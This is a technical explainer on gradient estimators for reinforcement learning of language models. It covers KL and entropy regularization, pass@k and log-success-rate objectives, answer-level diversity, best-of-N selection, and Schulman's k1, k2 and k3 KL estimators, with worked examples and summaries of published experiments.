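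The full regularized objective behaves the same way. At its optimum, the adjusted reward R(y) − β[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)] is equal for all outputs that the reference can produce. In the earlier example with β = 1, it is 0.620 for both A and B, so moving probability between them doesn't improve the objective. If the baseline is also 0.620, every one-sample gradient estimate at the optimum is zero.

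Constants affect the variance of the estimates away from the optimum. Tang and Munos describe the true KL divergence as a near-optimal baseline for the log-ratio. Since nobody can compute it, they subtract the average log-ratio of the other outputs in the batch, which adds no bias because it does not depend on the output being scored. In their 100-output test, this reduced the variance only slightly. Subtracting the true divergence can also increase the variance. In the two-output example at p = 0.9, the standard deviation of a one-sample reverse KL gradient is 0.417 with no baseline and 0.527 after subtracting the true divergence. Using no baseline but leaving in the 1 from the first variation happens to reduce it to 0.117.

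### Why the logarithm is special

For most separable functionals, the integrand term does not vanish, so the quantity that estimates the value is not the right reward. The collision probability, Σ_y π(y)², is a simple case. Its one-output estimate is π(y), but its first variation is 2π(y). Using π(y) as a reward gives

E_{y∼π}[ π(y) ∇log π(y) ] = Σ_y π(y) ∇π(y),

which is half the true gradient. In the table's example, this is 0.072 instead of 0.144. The other half is the integrand term.

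Here the error is only a factor of two, which a developer could correct by doubling the coefficient. With forward KL, even the sign can be wrong. Its one-output estimate, ρ(y) log ρ(y), is −0.327 for A and 8.047 for B in the same example. Using this estimate as a reward gives a gradient of −0.754, but the true gradient is 0.400. An optimizer meant to reduce forward KL would instead increase it by moving even more probability to A.

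The convenience of the log-ratio is in fact unique to the logarithm, at least when there are more than two outputs. To see why, write the integrand term for a general estimator g(y, π(y)):

Σ_y π(y) g′(y, π(y)) ∇π(y).

The gradients ∇π(y) sum to zero, but in a sufficiently flexible model they can otherwise take any values. The sum therefore vanishes in every direction only if the factor π(y)g′(y, π(y)) is the same for all outputs. Suppose this holds for every policy. Keep the probability of one output fixed and vary the probability of a second, letting a third make up the difference. The first output's factor stays the same, so the second's must too, even though its probability has changed. The factor is thus a constant c, the same for every output and every probability. Solving p g′(y, p) = c gives

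g(y, p) = c log p + d(y),

where d(y) can be any fixed function of the output.

The average of such a function is an expected reward plus a multiple of the entropy. Reverse KL has this form, with c = 1 and d(y) = −log π_ref(y), and so does the full regularized objective, with c = −β and d(y) = R(y) + β log π_ref(y). These are the only functionals for which a one-output estimate of the value can also serve as the reward for every policy. Single outputs are still enough to train a policy on other smooth separable functionals, but the reward must be the functional's first variation.

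The two-output case is an exception because changing one probability always changes the other. For example, p − p²/2 works there because its factor, p(1 − p), is the same for A and B.

Statisticians know this result from the theory of forecasting. A scoring rule assigns a penalty based on the forecast distribution and the outcome. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes a distribution P minimizes the expected penalty by reporting P. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, consider rules that use only the outcome x and its forecast probability p_x. With more than two possible outcomes, such a rule is proper only if it equals a(x) − λ log p_x with λ > 0. They credit the theorem to Bernardo (1979). *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) adds that, under the logarithmic rule, the expected extra penalty for reporting the wrong distribution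 is a KL divergence.

If P is the best report, a small change to the report cannot change the expected penalty to first order while outcomes still come from P. In training, the integrand term measures this same effect, because the sampling distribution stays at π while the probabilities inside the average change.

The forecasting theory also explains the missing factor of two for the collision probability. Dawid and colleagues give the Brier score as another proper rule. Its penalty, Σ_z p_z² − 2p_x, depends on the whole forecast, not just p_x. Its expected value is minus the collision probability, and its integrand term vanishes because the rule is proper. The negated penalty, 2π(y) − Σ_z π(z)², is therefore a valid reward for the collision probability. The sum is the same for all outputs, so it drops out as a baseline, leaving 2π(y).

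### Effective entropy

The constant c must be the same for every output, and a recent proposal shows the effect of varying it. An ordinary entropy bonus encourages variety among incorrect outputs as well as correct ones, and incorrect outputs are far more numerous. If the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, the entropy-regularized optimum makes each correct output e^(1/β) times as likely as each incorrect one. At β = 0.1 this factor is about 22,000, so if incorrect outputs outnumber correct ones by a million to one, the optimal policy is still wrong 98% of the time.

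Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Diversity*, replace the bonus with "effective entropy", which counts only correct outputs:

H_eff(π) = −Σ_y R(y) π(y) log π(y).

For β between 0 and 1, the policy that maximizes reward plus β H_eff provably divides its probability evenly among the correct outputs and gives none to the incorrect ones.

Effective entropy is separable, and −R(y) log π(y) estimates it from one output. The coefficient of the logarithm is −R(y), which differs between correct and incorrect outputs, so the 1 in the first variation, −R(y)(1 + log π(y)), no longer drops out. On average, it contributes minus the gradient of the probability of a correct answer.

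Suppose A is correct and B is not, with p = 0.9. The true gradient of the effective entropy is −0.081, but using −R(y) log π(y) as the reward gives +0.009. The sign is wrong because raising A's probability lowers H_eff once that probability exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37. The bonus therefore pushes a correct output's probability toward 1/e.

Fu and colleagues keep the 1 in their formula but point out that long texts almost never reach this threshold. For the same reason, omitting the 1 would hardly matter in practice. If a correct solution has a log-probability of −200, its weight is 199 with the 1 and 200 without it. Their code treats this weight as a constant. If the code differentiated it as well, the weight in this example would be 399 instead of 199.

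Effective entropy does not measure diversity alone. If Z is now the total probability of correct outputs, and H_correct is the entropy of the policy restricted to them, then

H_eff = Z H_correct − Z log Z.

A model that answers correctly half the time, with 1,000 equally likely correct outputs, has an effective entropy of 3.80. Doubling the number of correct outputs raises this to 4.15, but increasing accuracy from 50% to 60% with no new solutions raises it to 4.45. A bonus of this kind therefore rewards accuracy quite strongly, so better test scores alone would not show that the model had learned a wider range of solutions.

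Fu and colleagues trained two reasoning models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They added the bonus to GRPO, a variant of REINFORCE that compares each output's reward with those of other outputs for the same prompt. The table shows accuracy averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem.

| Training method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
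| GRPO | 48.4% | 58.9% |
| GRPO with ordinary entropy bonus | 48.7% | 59.2% |
| GRPO with constant bonus for correct outputs | 49.2% | 59.9% |
| GRPO with effective entropy | 50.6% | 61.1% |

Effective entropy beat plain GRPO by about two percentage points in each of three paired training runs at both model sizes. The constant bonus, which keeps the extra push toward correct outputs but doesn't depend on log π(y), accounts for 0.8 of the 2.2 points gained by the smaller model and 1.0 of the 2.2 gained by the larger. The rest, more than half the improvement, came from giving improbable correct solutions more weight. The share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts also rose on average, from 70.1% to 71.6% for the smaller model and from 77.2% to 78.5% for the larger, though not on every benchmark.

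A test of diversity separate from accuracy used 441 problems that both 7B models had solved at least eight times in 32 attempts. It took eight correct solutions per problem from each model and used a text-embedding model to group those that followed the same mathematical plan. The number of distinct strategies per problem rose from 2.31 with GRPO to 2.68 with effective entropy, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase was 0.24 to 0.50. Because each model contributed the same number of correct solutions, higher accuracy cannot explain the difference. The test leaves out problems that either model rarely solved, where a wider search for solutions would be most useful.

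## Objectives that one output cannot estimate

One output and its probability are enough to estimate a separable functional, but many useful objectives are not separable. A developer may want a model that solves a problem at least once in eight attempts, or one that reaches a wide variety of final answers. The first objective depends on the total probability of all correct outputs, and the second depends on the total probability of all outputs that end in the same answer. One output and its probability don't determine either total, so developers who train on these objectives need several outputs for each gradient estimate or have to accept some bias.

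In each case, the first variation serves as the reward, and any quantity in it that the sampled output does not provide has to come from other outputs.

### Functions of the success rate

Suppose R(y) is 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one. The expected reward is then the success rate, p = Σ_y π(y)R(y). By the chain rule, the first variation of any smooth function f(p) is f′(p)R(y). We can compute R(y) from a single sampled output y, but f′(p) depends on the probability of every correct output.

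Two common choices of f are pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent outputs is correct, and the logarithm of p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, with first variation k(1 − p)^(k−1) R(y),

log p, with first variation R(y)/p.

For a single prompt, f′(p) is the same for all outputs, so every increasing f gives a gradient in the same direction. The choice of f matters because training averages gradients over many prompts, and f′(p) sets each prompt's weight. *Reinforce-Ada* (Xiong, Ye et al., 2025) uses this to shift training toward hard prompts. The table gives f′(p) for three success rates.

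| Success rate | Expected reward | pass@8 | log p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.83 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 7.46 | 100 |

Pass@8 gives almost no weight to a prompt that the model already solves half the time, because eight attempts almost always include a success. Under the logarithm, a prompt's weight keeps growing as its success probability p falls.

### Estimating pass@k

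Pass@k is a polynomial of degree k in the output probabilities, so k scored outputs are enough for an unbiased estimate. With n ≥ k outputs, of which c are correct, the standard estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. This is the share of all groups of k that contain at least one correct output. With four outputs, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain the correct one, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5.

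*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) extends the method to the gradient. It multiplies the score of a correct output by k/n, and the score of an incorrect output by k/n times the share of groups of k − 1 other outputs that contain a success. Multiplied by n, these weights average k for a correct output and k − k(1 − p)^(k−1) for an incorrect one. The difference, k(1 − p)^(k−1), is exactly the first variation. The average for incorrect outputs is a constant included in both cases, so it drops out of the expected gradient.

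They also derive a lower-variance version, which gives incorrect outputs no weight and credits a correct output only for groups in which it is the sole success. Averaging over many groups is important. If n = k, there is only one group, and *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) points out that the gradient is then zero unless exactly one output succeeds. At p = 0.5, exactly one output succeeds in only 3% of batches of eight. With 16 outputs and k still equal to 8, 77% of batches give a non-zero gradient.

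Log-probabilities do not reduce the number of outputs needed to estimate pass@k without bias. The average of an estimator that uses fewer than k outputs and their probabilities is a sum of terms, each of which depends on the probabilities of fewer than k outputs. If we pair k correct outputs with k incorrect ones and move a small probability εᵢ from the incorrect output to the correct one in pair i, each term depends on fewer than k of these amounts. But pass@k becomes 1 − (1 − p − ε₁ − … − ε_k)^k, where p is the original probability of a correct output. Expanding this produces the product of all k amounts, which no sum of such terms can match.

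Walder and Karkhanis trained Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model using 16 outputs per prompt. They compared ordinary training, training for pass@8, and ordinary training with an entropy bonus whose coefficient they tuned for each benchmark. The benchmarks were competition mathematics problems (MATH) and an easy subset of the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles.

| Training objective | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@16 | ARC, pass@1 | ARC, pass@16 |
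|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 22.2% | 42.6% | 2.0% | 8.2% |
| Expected reward plus entropy | 20.9% | 44.0% | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| pass@8 | 20.7% | 48.4% | 26.7% | 44.5% |

On MATH, training for pass@8 lowered single-attempt accuracy by 1.5 points and raised accuracy over 16 attempts by almost six points. On the puzzles it improved both by a wide margin, probably because ordinary training found too few solutions to learn from. The entropy bonus helped much less in both tests, plausibly because it rewards variety whether or not that variety leads to a solution. Training for pass@8 first and switching to pass@1 after 1,500 steps improved accuracy over several attempts without lowering single-attempt accuracy.

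### The logarithm of the success rate

Supervised training usually maximizes the log-probability of a correct answer, and log p is the equivalent for a model that reasons at length before answering. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that its gradient is the average score of the correct outputs alone:

∇log p = Σ_y [π(y)R(y)/p] ∇log π(y).

The quantity in brackets is the probability of y given that the output is correct.

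Since log p = −Σ_{k≥1} (1 − p)^k / k, its gradient is also a weighted sum of the pass@k gradients, with weight 1/k for each k. The series has infinitely many terms, so by the argument about paired outputs, no fixed number of sampled outputs can give an unbiased estimate, even when their probabilities are known. This holds if the possible correct outputs and the possible incorrect outputs each outnumber the draws. Ordinary training on expected reward keeps only the first term of the gradient series.

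A natural estimate draws N outputs and averages the scores of the successes, or returns zero if there are none. Its average is the true gradient times the probability of at least one success, so the weight on ∇p is

[1 − (1 − p)^N] / p

instead of 1/p. This is exactly the sum of the first N terms of the series. REINFORCE divides the summed scores of the successes by the number of outputs, while this estimate divides by the number of successes. With 16 outputs, the weight is 8.1 instead of 10 at p = 0.1, but only 14.9 instead of 100 at p = 0.01. Drawing more outputs therefore brings the training objective closer to log p as well as reducing noise. In tests on mathematical reasoning, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that the resulting models made up to 20 times more efficient use of repeated attempts than models trained with GRPO.

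Estimating log p has the same problem. The logarithm of the observed success rate is minus infinity whenever every attempt fails. Van Opheusden and colleagues avoid this in their comparison by adding one to both the number of successes and the number of draws. At p = 0.01 with 16 draws, this estimate averages −2.73, while the true value is −4.61. Summing such estimates over many prompts makes the problem worse, because the total bias grows in proportion to the number of prompts, while the standard deviation grows only with its square root.

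The earlier method of waiting for a repeat removes this bias, and here any correct output ends the wait. If the first success comes on draw N, the estimate of log p is

−(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1))

or 0 if N = 1. This takes 1/p draws on average, or 100 at p = 0.01. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) cites a theorem by DeGroot that describes what such waiting can achieve. A function of the failure rate, q = 1 − p, has an unbiased estimator under this kind of sampling exactly when it has a power series in q that is valid for all |q| < 1. Both log p and 1/p qualify.

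The gradient, ∇log p, is even simpler to estimate. The first success is a random draw from the correct outputs, so its score alone is an unbiased estimate.

Xiong and colleagues use this idea in a training method that keeps sampling each prompt until it has collected a set number of successes. A second version predicts each prompt's success rate, p, from earlier training steps. It assigns outputs in proportion to 1/√p and multiplies the gradient by another 1/√p, so that hard prompts do not use up the whole budget. The researchers report convergence up to twice as fast as GRPO's for the same total number of outputs. The extra draws seem worthwhile because a model can solve many problems that it fails in a small sample. In one of their measurements, a small mathematics model solved 26.5% of a set of problems on a single attempt but 81.3% within 256 attempts.

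### Entropy over final answers

Many different texts can lead to the same answer. Let ν(z) be the total probability of all texts whose final answer is z. The entropy of ν measures the variety of answers, and its first variation is

−log ν(z) − 1, where z is the answer in text y.

The model reports π(y), but ν(z) also includes every other text that reaches z.

Suppose a policy produces four equally likely texts, three with the answer 7 and one with the answer 9. The entropy of the texts is log 4 = 1.386, and the entropy of the answers is 0.562. The remaining 0.824 comes from variation among the three texts that answer 7. An ordinary entropy bonus gives all four texts the same reward, 1.386, so its gradient is zero. An answer-level bonus gives 0.288 to each text that answers 7 and 1.386 to the one that answers 9. If that bonus makes the two answers equally likely while keeping the three texts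 equally likely, the entropy of the answers rises to 0.693 but the entropy of the texts falls to 1.242.

Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, avoid differentiating through ν by introducing an auxiliary target distribution q over answers. When the objective is answer entropy minus β KL(π‖π_ref), they hold q fixed and give each text the reward β log q(z). This reward does not depend on the policy, so single outputs are enough for training. They then hold the policy fixed and choose the q that agrees with the original objective. For entropy, this q is proportional to ν(z)^(−1/β), so rare answers get a high target probability. In the example with β = 1, q is 0.25 for 7 and 0.75 for 9, and the rewards differ by 1.099, as do the values of −log ν.

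The auxiliary distribution separates the two problems, but it doesn't remove the need to know ν. In practice, Mohri and colleagues count how often each answer appears in a group of K outputs and use −log(count/K) as the reward. Other researchers had already proposed this reward on intuitive grounds. The reward is biased, because an answer that appears once in a group of eight gets log 8 ≈ 2.08 whether its probability is one in ten or one in a million.

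The target also has to change gradually along with the policy. Alternating between the best q and the best policy can cycle forever, as the four-text example shows, although Mohri and colleagues state that it converges to the optimum. If the reference makes all four texts equally likely and β = 1, the first target moves the policy to equal probabilities for the answers 7 and 9. The next target is then also equal for 7 and 9, which returns the policy to the reference, and the cycle repeats. Small gradient steps with a frequently updated target converge to the optimum, where the answer 7 has probability 0.634.

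Their experiments with language models used the framework for a different purpose, to train models to give consistent answers. The researchers paraphrased each training question and rewarded outputs that matched the most common answer across both wordings, without using the correct answers. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 73.7% to 81.5% for one small model and by 3.2 and 5.3 points for two others. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the share of outputs that exactly matched a correct answer barely changed. Rewarding each output for its average similarity to the others raised that share more, from 32.0% to 45.5% for one model and from 39.1% to 47.9% for another. These results support training on agreement between answers, but the experiments didn't test whether the entropy version produces more varied answers.

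When there are few possible answers, sampling more texts until the first text's answer comes up again gives an unbiased estimate of −log ν(z), which can serve as that text's reward. The average number of extra samples equals the number of answers the model can give, which is five for a multiple-choice question with five options. For open-ended questions it can be enormous, because it includes every answer with nonzero probability, however small.

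### Matching a target distribution of answers

Squared distances require far fewer outputs to estimate than entropy. Suppose a developer wants the model's answers to follow a given distribution q, as when a model simulates coin flips or survey respondents. The squared distance Σ_z [ν(z) − q(z)]² has first variation 2[ν(z) − q(z)]. It is a degree-two polynomial in ν, so two outputs are enough to estimate its gradient.

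Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, use groups of 64. They give each output the reward

2[q(z) − (share of the other outputs with answer z)],

which is positive when the group produces an answer too rarely. Leaving out the scored output makes the expected update exactly the negative gradient of the squared distance. If an output counted itself, its answer would seem more common than it is. This error is largest for rare answers, so the extra penalty on them would push the policy to concentrate on fewer answers.

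GRPO then reintroduces a little of this bias by subtracting the group's average reward. A baseline is harmless only if it does not depend on the scored output, but this average does, since each output's answer affects the rewards of all the others. For a group of G outputs, the subtraction multiplies the correct update by (G − 1)/G and adds 1/G times the gradient of the collision probability, Σ_z ν(z)². With G = 64 and a fully flexible policy, this moves the optimum by at most 0.016 in total variation distance.

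Giving the whole group a single score doesn't work in GRPO, because every output gets the same reward and subtracting the average leaves zero. Arabi and colleagues tried to fix this by comparing four groups of 64 outputs for the same prompt. On most training targets, the typical error was the same after training as before. The group score is also a biased objective, because even a perfect sampler's 64 outputs rarely match the target exactly.

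Rewarding individual answers worked much better. When asked to simulate a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, a 1.5-billion-parameter model initially gave heads a probability of 67.8%, and training reduced this to 4.1%. On types of distribution not seen in training, the median excess error relative to a perfect sampler fell from 0.589 to 0.376. Supervised training on the exact target probabilities reduced it to 0.406, but cut the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.4% to 48.2%. After training with the group-based reward, the MMLU score was 58.3%.

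### Visited states

The same problem arises in another form for robots and game-playing programs. A state is an agent's situation, such as its position in a maze, and exploration methods often try to maximize the entropy of the states the agent visits. This entropy is a "general utility", meaning a function of how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. If d(s) is the probability of visiting state s, the first variation of the entropy is −log d(s) − 1.

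The policy gives the probability of each action the agent takes, but not d(s). Suppose the agent starts at position 0 and twice steps left or right with equal probability. It ends at 0 half the time, because left then right and right then left both lead there. Each of these routes has probability 0.25, so using the route's log-probability would give a reward of 1.386 instead of the correct 0.693.

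A random environment adds a further difficulty. The probability of a route then includes the environment's probabilities, such as the chance that a wheel slips. These don't depend on θ, so their derivative is zero and the agent can compute the score without them. But they affect d(s), so the agent has to estimate d(s) from repeated runs or fit a separate model of the visited states.

Ordinary text generation does not have this problem. If the state is the exact sequence of tokens so far, only one route leads to it, so the probability of reaching it is the product of the token probabilities. The problem does arise when different sequences lead to the same state, as when a model operates a website and several series of clicks open the same page.

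### Best-of-N selection

In practice, developers often draw N outputs and keep the one with the highest reward. Pass@k is the version of this objective with rewards of 0 and 1. For graded rewards, let G(r) be the probability that an output's reward is at most r. The expected reward of the best of N outputs then has the first variation

δF(y) = −∫ N G(r)^(N−1) dr, with r running from R(y) to the highest possible reward.

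The rest of the policy enters through G, because the value of an output depends on how often the other N − 1 outputs would beat it.

This objective can favour variety even without an entropy bonus. Takakura and colleagues give an example in which outputs are numbers y between 0 and 1, some users have the reward 1 − y², and others have 1 − (1 − y)². If each user sees a single output, the policy with the highest average reward always outputs 0.5, and every user gets a reward of 0.75. If each user can pick the better of two outputs, the best policy spreads its outputs evenly between 0 and 1, and the average reward rises to 0.833.

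Best-of-N reward is a polynomial of degree N, so N outputs are enough for an unbiased estimate. Walder and Karkhanis sort n ≥ N rewards from lowest to highest and count the groups of N in which each reward is the largest. Takakura and colleagues' non-linear GRPO instead computes the first variation with G replaced by the observed distribution of rewards in a group of M outputs, and uses the result as the reward in GRPO. This method works with any M, even one below N, and with objectives that are not polynomials, but it is biased.

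The bias can be large in small groups. With rewards of 0 and 1, p = 0.5, N = 4 and M = 8, the true first variation is 0.5 lower for an incorrect output than for a correct one. The estimated gap averages 0.90, partly because the incorrect output counts itself among the failures. Leaving that output out of its own count reduces the gap to 0.71, and counting groups without repetition gives exactly 0.5. With only two reward values, this error disappears in GRPO's usual normalization, which divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. The same step removes the factor f′(p), so non-linear GRPO then gives the same updates as ordinary GRPO. The method is therefore useful mainly for graded rewards or combinations of several objectives.

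Takakura and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the estimated first variation falls in proportion to 1/M, regardless of the number of possible texts, because only the distribution of rewards matters. But for N = 4 and M = 8, the group size they used, their bound is 4.5 times the largest possible squared error, so it is uninformative. They also prove that the policy approaches the optimum exponentially fast, up to a remaining gap of at most 2(ε + δ)/β, where ε is the squared error of the first variation, δ is the squared error from imperfect optimization, and β is the strength of the KL penalty.

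The experiments give better evidence for small groups. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model, with eight outputs per prompt, on two conflicting rewards, one for responses of about 50 tokens and one for about 150. Ordinary GRPO produced medium-length responses, while non-linear GRPO produced both short and long ones, even when N was 16, twice the group size. In a second test, they trained a model to be helpful and harmless. Non-linear GRPO gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness when they selected the best of four outputs, but it did not beat ordinary training when they used a single output.

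A softer form of selection chooses outputs with probability proportional to π(y)exp(R(y)/τ), where a smaller τ makes the selection stricter. Its expected reward has the first variation

δF(y) = [exp(R(y)/τ)/Z] × [R(y) − R̄],

where Z is the average of exp(R/τ) under π and R̄ is the expected reward after selection. One output supplies R(y), but both Z and R̄ are averages over the whole policy. Because Z is in the denominator, the objective is not a polynomial, and inserting group averages into the formula leaves some bias for any fixed group size.

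### Rényi entropy

The Rényi entropies are a family of diversity measures that includes Shannon entropy as a limit. For an order α greater than 0 and different from 1,

H_α(π) = log[Σ_y π(y)^α] / (1 − α),

and the formula approaches Shannon entropy as α approaches 1. The sum inside the logarithm is separable, but its logarithm is not. The first variation is

α π(y)^(α−1) / [(1 − α) Σ_z π(z)^α],

whose numerator comes from one output and whose denominator depends on the whole policy.

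Rényi entropy of order 2 is −log S, where S = Σ_y π(y)² is the collision probability. The probability π(y) of one sampled output is an unbiased estimate of S, but −log π(y) is a biased estimate of the Rényi entropy, because its average is the Shannon entropy. For a policy with two outputs of probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the Shannon entropy is 0.325 and the Rényi entropy is 0.198.

The denominator is the same for all outputs, so for one prompt it changes only the size of the gradient. If Rényi entropy is the whole objective, a developer can drop the logarithm and minimize S using single outputs. If the objective also includes a reward, the denominator, which changes with the policy, sets the strength of the bonus relative to the reward.

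An auxiliary number can take its place, much as the auxiliary distribution did for answer entropy. For any c > 0,

−log S ≥ 1 − log c − S/c,

with equality when c = S. With c held fixed, the right-hand side is separable and has the first variation −2π(y)/c, so one output is enough for each update. A developer could keep c close to S with a running average of π(y) from recent outputs. If c is 10% too high, the bonus is about 9% too weak.

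A developer can also estimate the first variation without bias by drawing independent pairs of outputs until the two outputs in a pair match. The number of pairs drawn averages 1/S, and the estimate is that number times −2π(y), where y is a separate output. This takes 1.2 pairs on average for the 0.9 to 0.1 policy and 10^47 for a uniform policy over ten-token texts. Even the running average can be far off for text, because one rarely sampled output may contribute half of S. A developer can still train on Rényi entropy, but for long texts usually only with the biased gradient.

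## k1, k2 and k3 as estimates of the KL divergence

One output and its log-probabilities give an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL divergence, but a very noisy one when the policy is close to the reference. Schulman compares three ways of estimating the divergence from this information. With ρ(y) = π_ref(y)/π(y) and outputs sampled from π, they are

k1 = −log ρ,

k2 = ½(log ρ)²,

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ.

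All three are in use. According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), OpenAI used k1 to train InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, and DeepSeek used k3 for its mathematics model DeepSeekMath. Zhang and colleagues mention REINFORCE++, a variant of REINFORCE that uses k2. This section covers how well each formula measures the divergence, for instance on a chart that developers watch during training, and not their gradients, which behave quite differently.

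The table applies the formulas to a policy that gives A probability 0.9 and B probability 0.1, with a reference that gives each probability 0.5. The true KL divergence is 0.368.

| Estimator | If A | If B | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0.659 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.337 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.674 |

k1 is the plain log-ratio, which is unbiased but negative whenever the sampled output is more probable under the reference than under the policy.

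### Why k2 is biased but often close

k2 squares the log-ratio, so it is never negative, and every sample shows how far apart the two probabilities are, whichever is larger. The price is bias. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* gives the average as

E[k2] = ½ Var(log ρ) + ½ KL(π‖π_ref)²,

which is 0.217 + 0.068 = 0.285 in the example. Drawing more outputs brings the estimate closer to 0.285, not to 0.368.

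Schulman explains why this bias is small for close policies by using f-divergences, a family of measures that includes KL divergence in both directions. Wang, Liu and Liu (2018), in *Variational Inference with Tail-adaptive f-Divergence*, define them, in the present notation, as

D_f = E_{y∼π}[ f(ρ(y)) ] − f(1),

where f is a convex function. Choosing f(t) = −log t gives the reverse KL divergence, and f(t) = t log t gives the forward one. The average of k2 has the same form, with f(t) = ½(log t)².

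Now write ρ = 1 + ε. If the policy can produce every output that the reference can, ρ averages to 1 under π, because Σ_y π(y) × π_ref(y)/π(y) = Σ_y π_ref(y) = 1. So ε averages to zero. Expanding f around 1 gives

E[f(ρ)] − f(1) ≈ ½ f″(1) E[ε²],

and the slope of f at 1 has no effect. The second derivative at 1 is 1 for both −log t and ½(log t)², so k2 and the true divergence agree to second order. They differ only in terms with ε³ and higher powers, which are tiny when every ratio is close to 1.

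Schulman calls the average of k2 an f-divergence, which is not quite right, because an f-divergence requires a convex f. The function f(t) = ½(log t)² is convex only up to t = e, or about 2.72, and output B in the example has a ratio of 5. The second-order argument still holds, since it uses only the behaviour of f near 1.

A biased estimate can be the most accurate one from a small sample. In the two-output example, k2 has a lower mean squared error than k1 for batches of up to 46 outputs, and a lower one than k3 for up to 49. In larger batches, k2's bias outweighs its lower variance. Tang and Munos saw the same pattern in a simulation that averaged the squared error over 100 repetitions. k2 had a lower error than k1 at small sample sizes, but its error stopped falling as the sample grew, while k1's continued to fall. k3 had a lower error than k1 overall.

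### The control variate in k3

Statisticians reduce the noise in an estimate by adding a control variate, a quantity whose average they know and which tends to be high when the estimate is low. Here that quantity is ρ − 1, which averages to zero. For any fixed coefficient λ,

−log ρ + λ(ρ − 1)

is therefore an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL divergence. With λ = 0 it is k1, and with λ = 1 it is k3.

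Schulman chose λ = 1 because it guarantees that the estimate is never negative. The logarithm is concave, so its graph never rises above its tangent at ρ = 1, which is the line ρ − 1. k3 is the vertical gap between the line and the curve. For any other λ, the estimate is still zero at ρ = 1 but has a nonzero slope there, so it becomes negative on one side.

The coefficient with the lowest variance is a different matter. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, show that the covariance between −log ρ and ρ − 1 is exactly

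−KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π).

The covariance is never positive, so a small positive λ always helps if the policies differ and ρ has a finite variance. The best value is

λ_best = [KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π)] / Var(ρ).

When the two policies are close, both divergences are about half of Var(ρ), so λ_best is close to 1 and k3 is nearly optimal. In the two-output example, Var(ρ) is 1.778 and the divergences add up to 0.879, so λ_best is 0.494. With that coefficient, A and B both give 0.368, so the estimate has no noise. With more than two outputs, some noise normally remains. But computing λ_best requires knowing the divergence, which is the quantity being estimated.

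The variance is a quadratic function of λ, symmetric around λ_best, so λ = 1 beats λ = 0 only if λ_best is above one half. In other words, k3 is less noisy than k1 exactly when

Var(ρ) < 2 [KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π)].

In the example, the right-hand side is 1.758, just below 1.778, so k3 is slightly noisier than k1 in the table.

### Schulman's Gaussian tests

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and different means, using ten million samples for each pair. The first two rows of the table show the results, and the other two come from exact formulas for Gaussians that are further apart. All figures are relative to the true divergence.

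| Distance between means | True KL | Bias of k2 | Std. dev. of k1 | Std. dev. of k2 | Std. dev. of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.2% | 20 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 2 | 1.73 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 1 | 2.45 | 3.52 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 225% | 0.67 | 3.32 | 20.0 |

At a divergence of 0.005, reducing the standard deviation of the averaged estimate to a tenth of the true value takes 40,000 samples with k1 but only about 200 with k2 or k3, and the bias of k2 is negligible. At 0.5, k2 overestimates the divergence by a quarter, while k3 is unbiased and has a slightly lower standard deviation than k2, so Schulman concluded that k3 appeared strictly better than k2.

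That conclusion depends on the policies being fairly close. For these Gaussians, k3 becomes noisier than k1 once the divergence exceeds about 0.63, and its variance then grows exponentially with the divergence. k2 gets worse more slowly, but its bias keeps rising. (It can also err in the other direction, as in the two-output example, where it is 23% too low.)

The correction in k3 works for other f-divergences too. Subtracting f′(1)(ρ − 1) from f(ρ) − f(1) leaves the average unchanged and makes the estimate non-negative, because a convex function lies above its tangent. For the forward KL divergence, Schulman's estimator is ρ log ρ − (ρ − 1). In the two-output example, it gives 0.118 for A and 4.047 for B, which average to the correct value, 0.511. Its standard deviation is 1.18, compared with 2.51 for the uncorrected estimate, ρ log ρ.

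### When the ratio has a heavy tail

k3 contains ρ itself, whereas k1 contains only its logarithm. An output that is a million times more probable under the reference than under the policy adds about a million to k3 but changes k1 by only −13.8. Such outputs are rare in samples from the policy, so a batch usually contains none of them, and then one appears and dominates the average.

Wang and colleagues note that the ratio ρ tends to have a heavy tail when the sampling distribution is more peaked than the other. Take two Gaussians with the same mean, where the policy has variance σ² and the reference has a larger variance s². The probability that ρ exceeds a large value t then falls roughly like t^(−α), with α = s²/(s² − σ²). The variance of ρ is infinite when α is 2 or less, meaning the reference has at least twice the policy's variance. At exactly twice, the KL divergence is only 0.097,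 and k1 has a finite standard deviation of 0.354. A small divergence therefore doesn't guarantee that k3 is usable.

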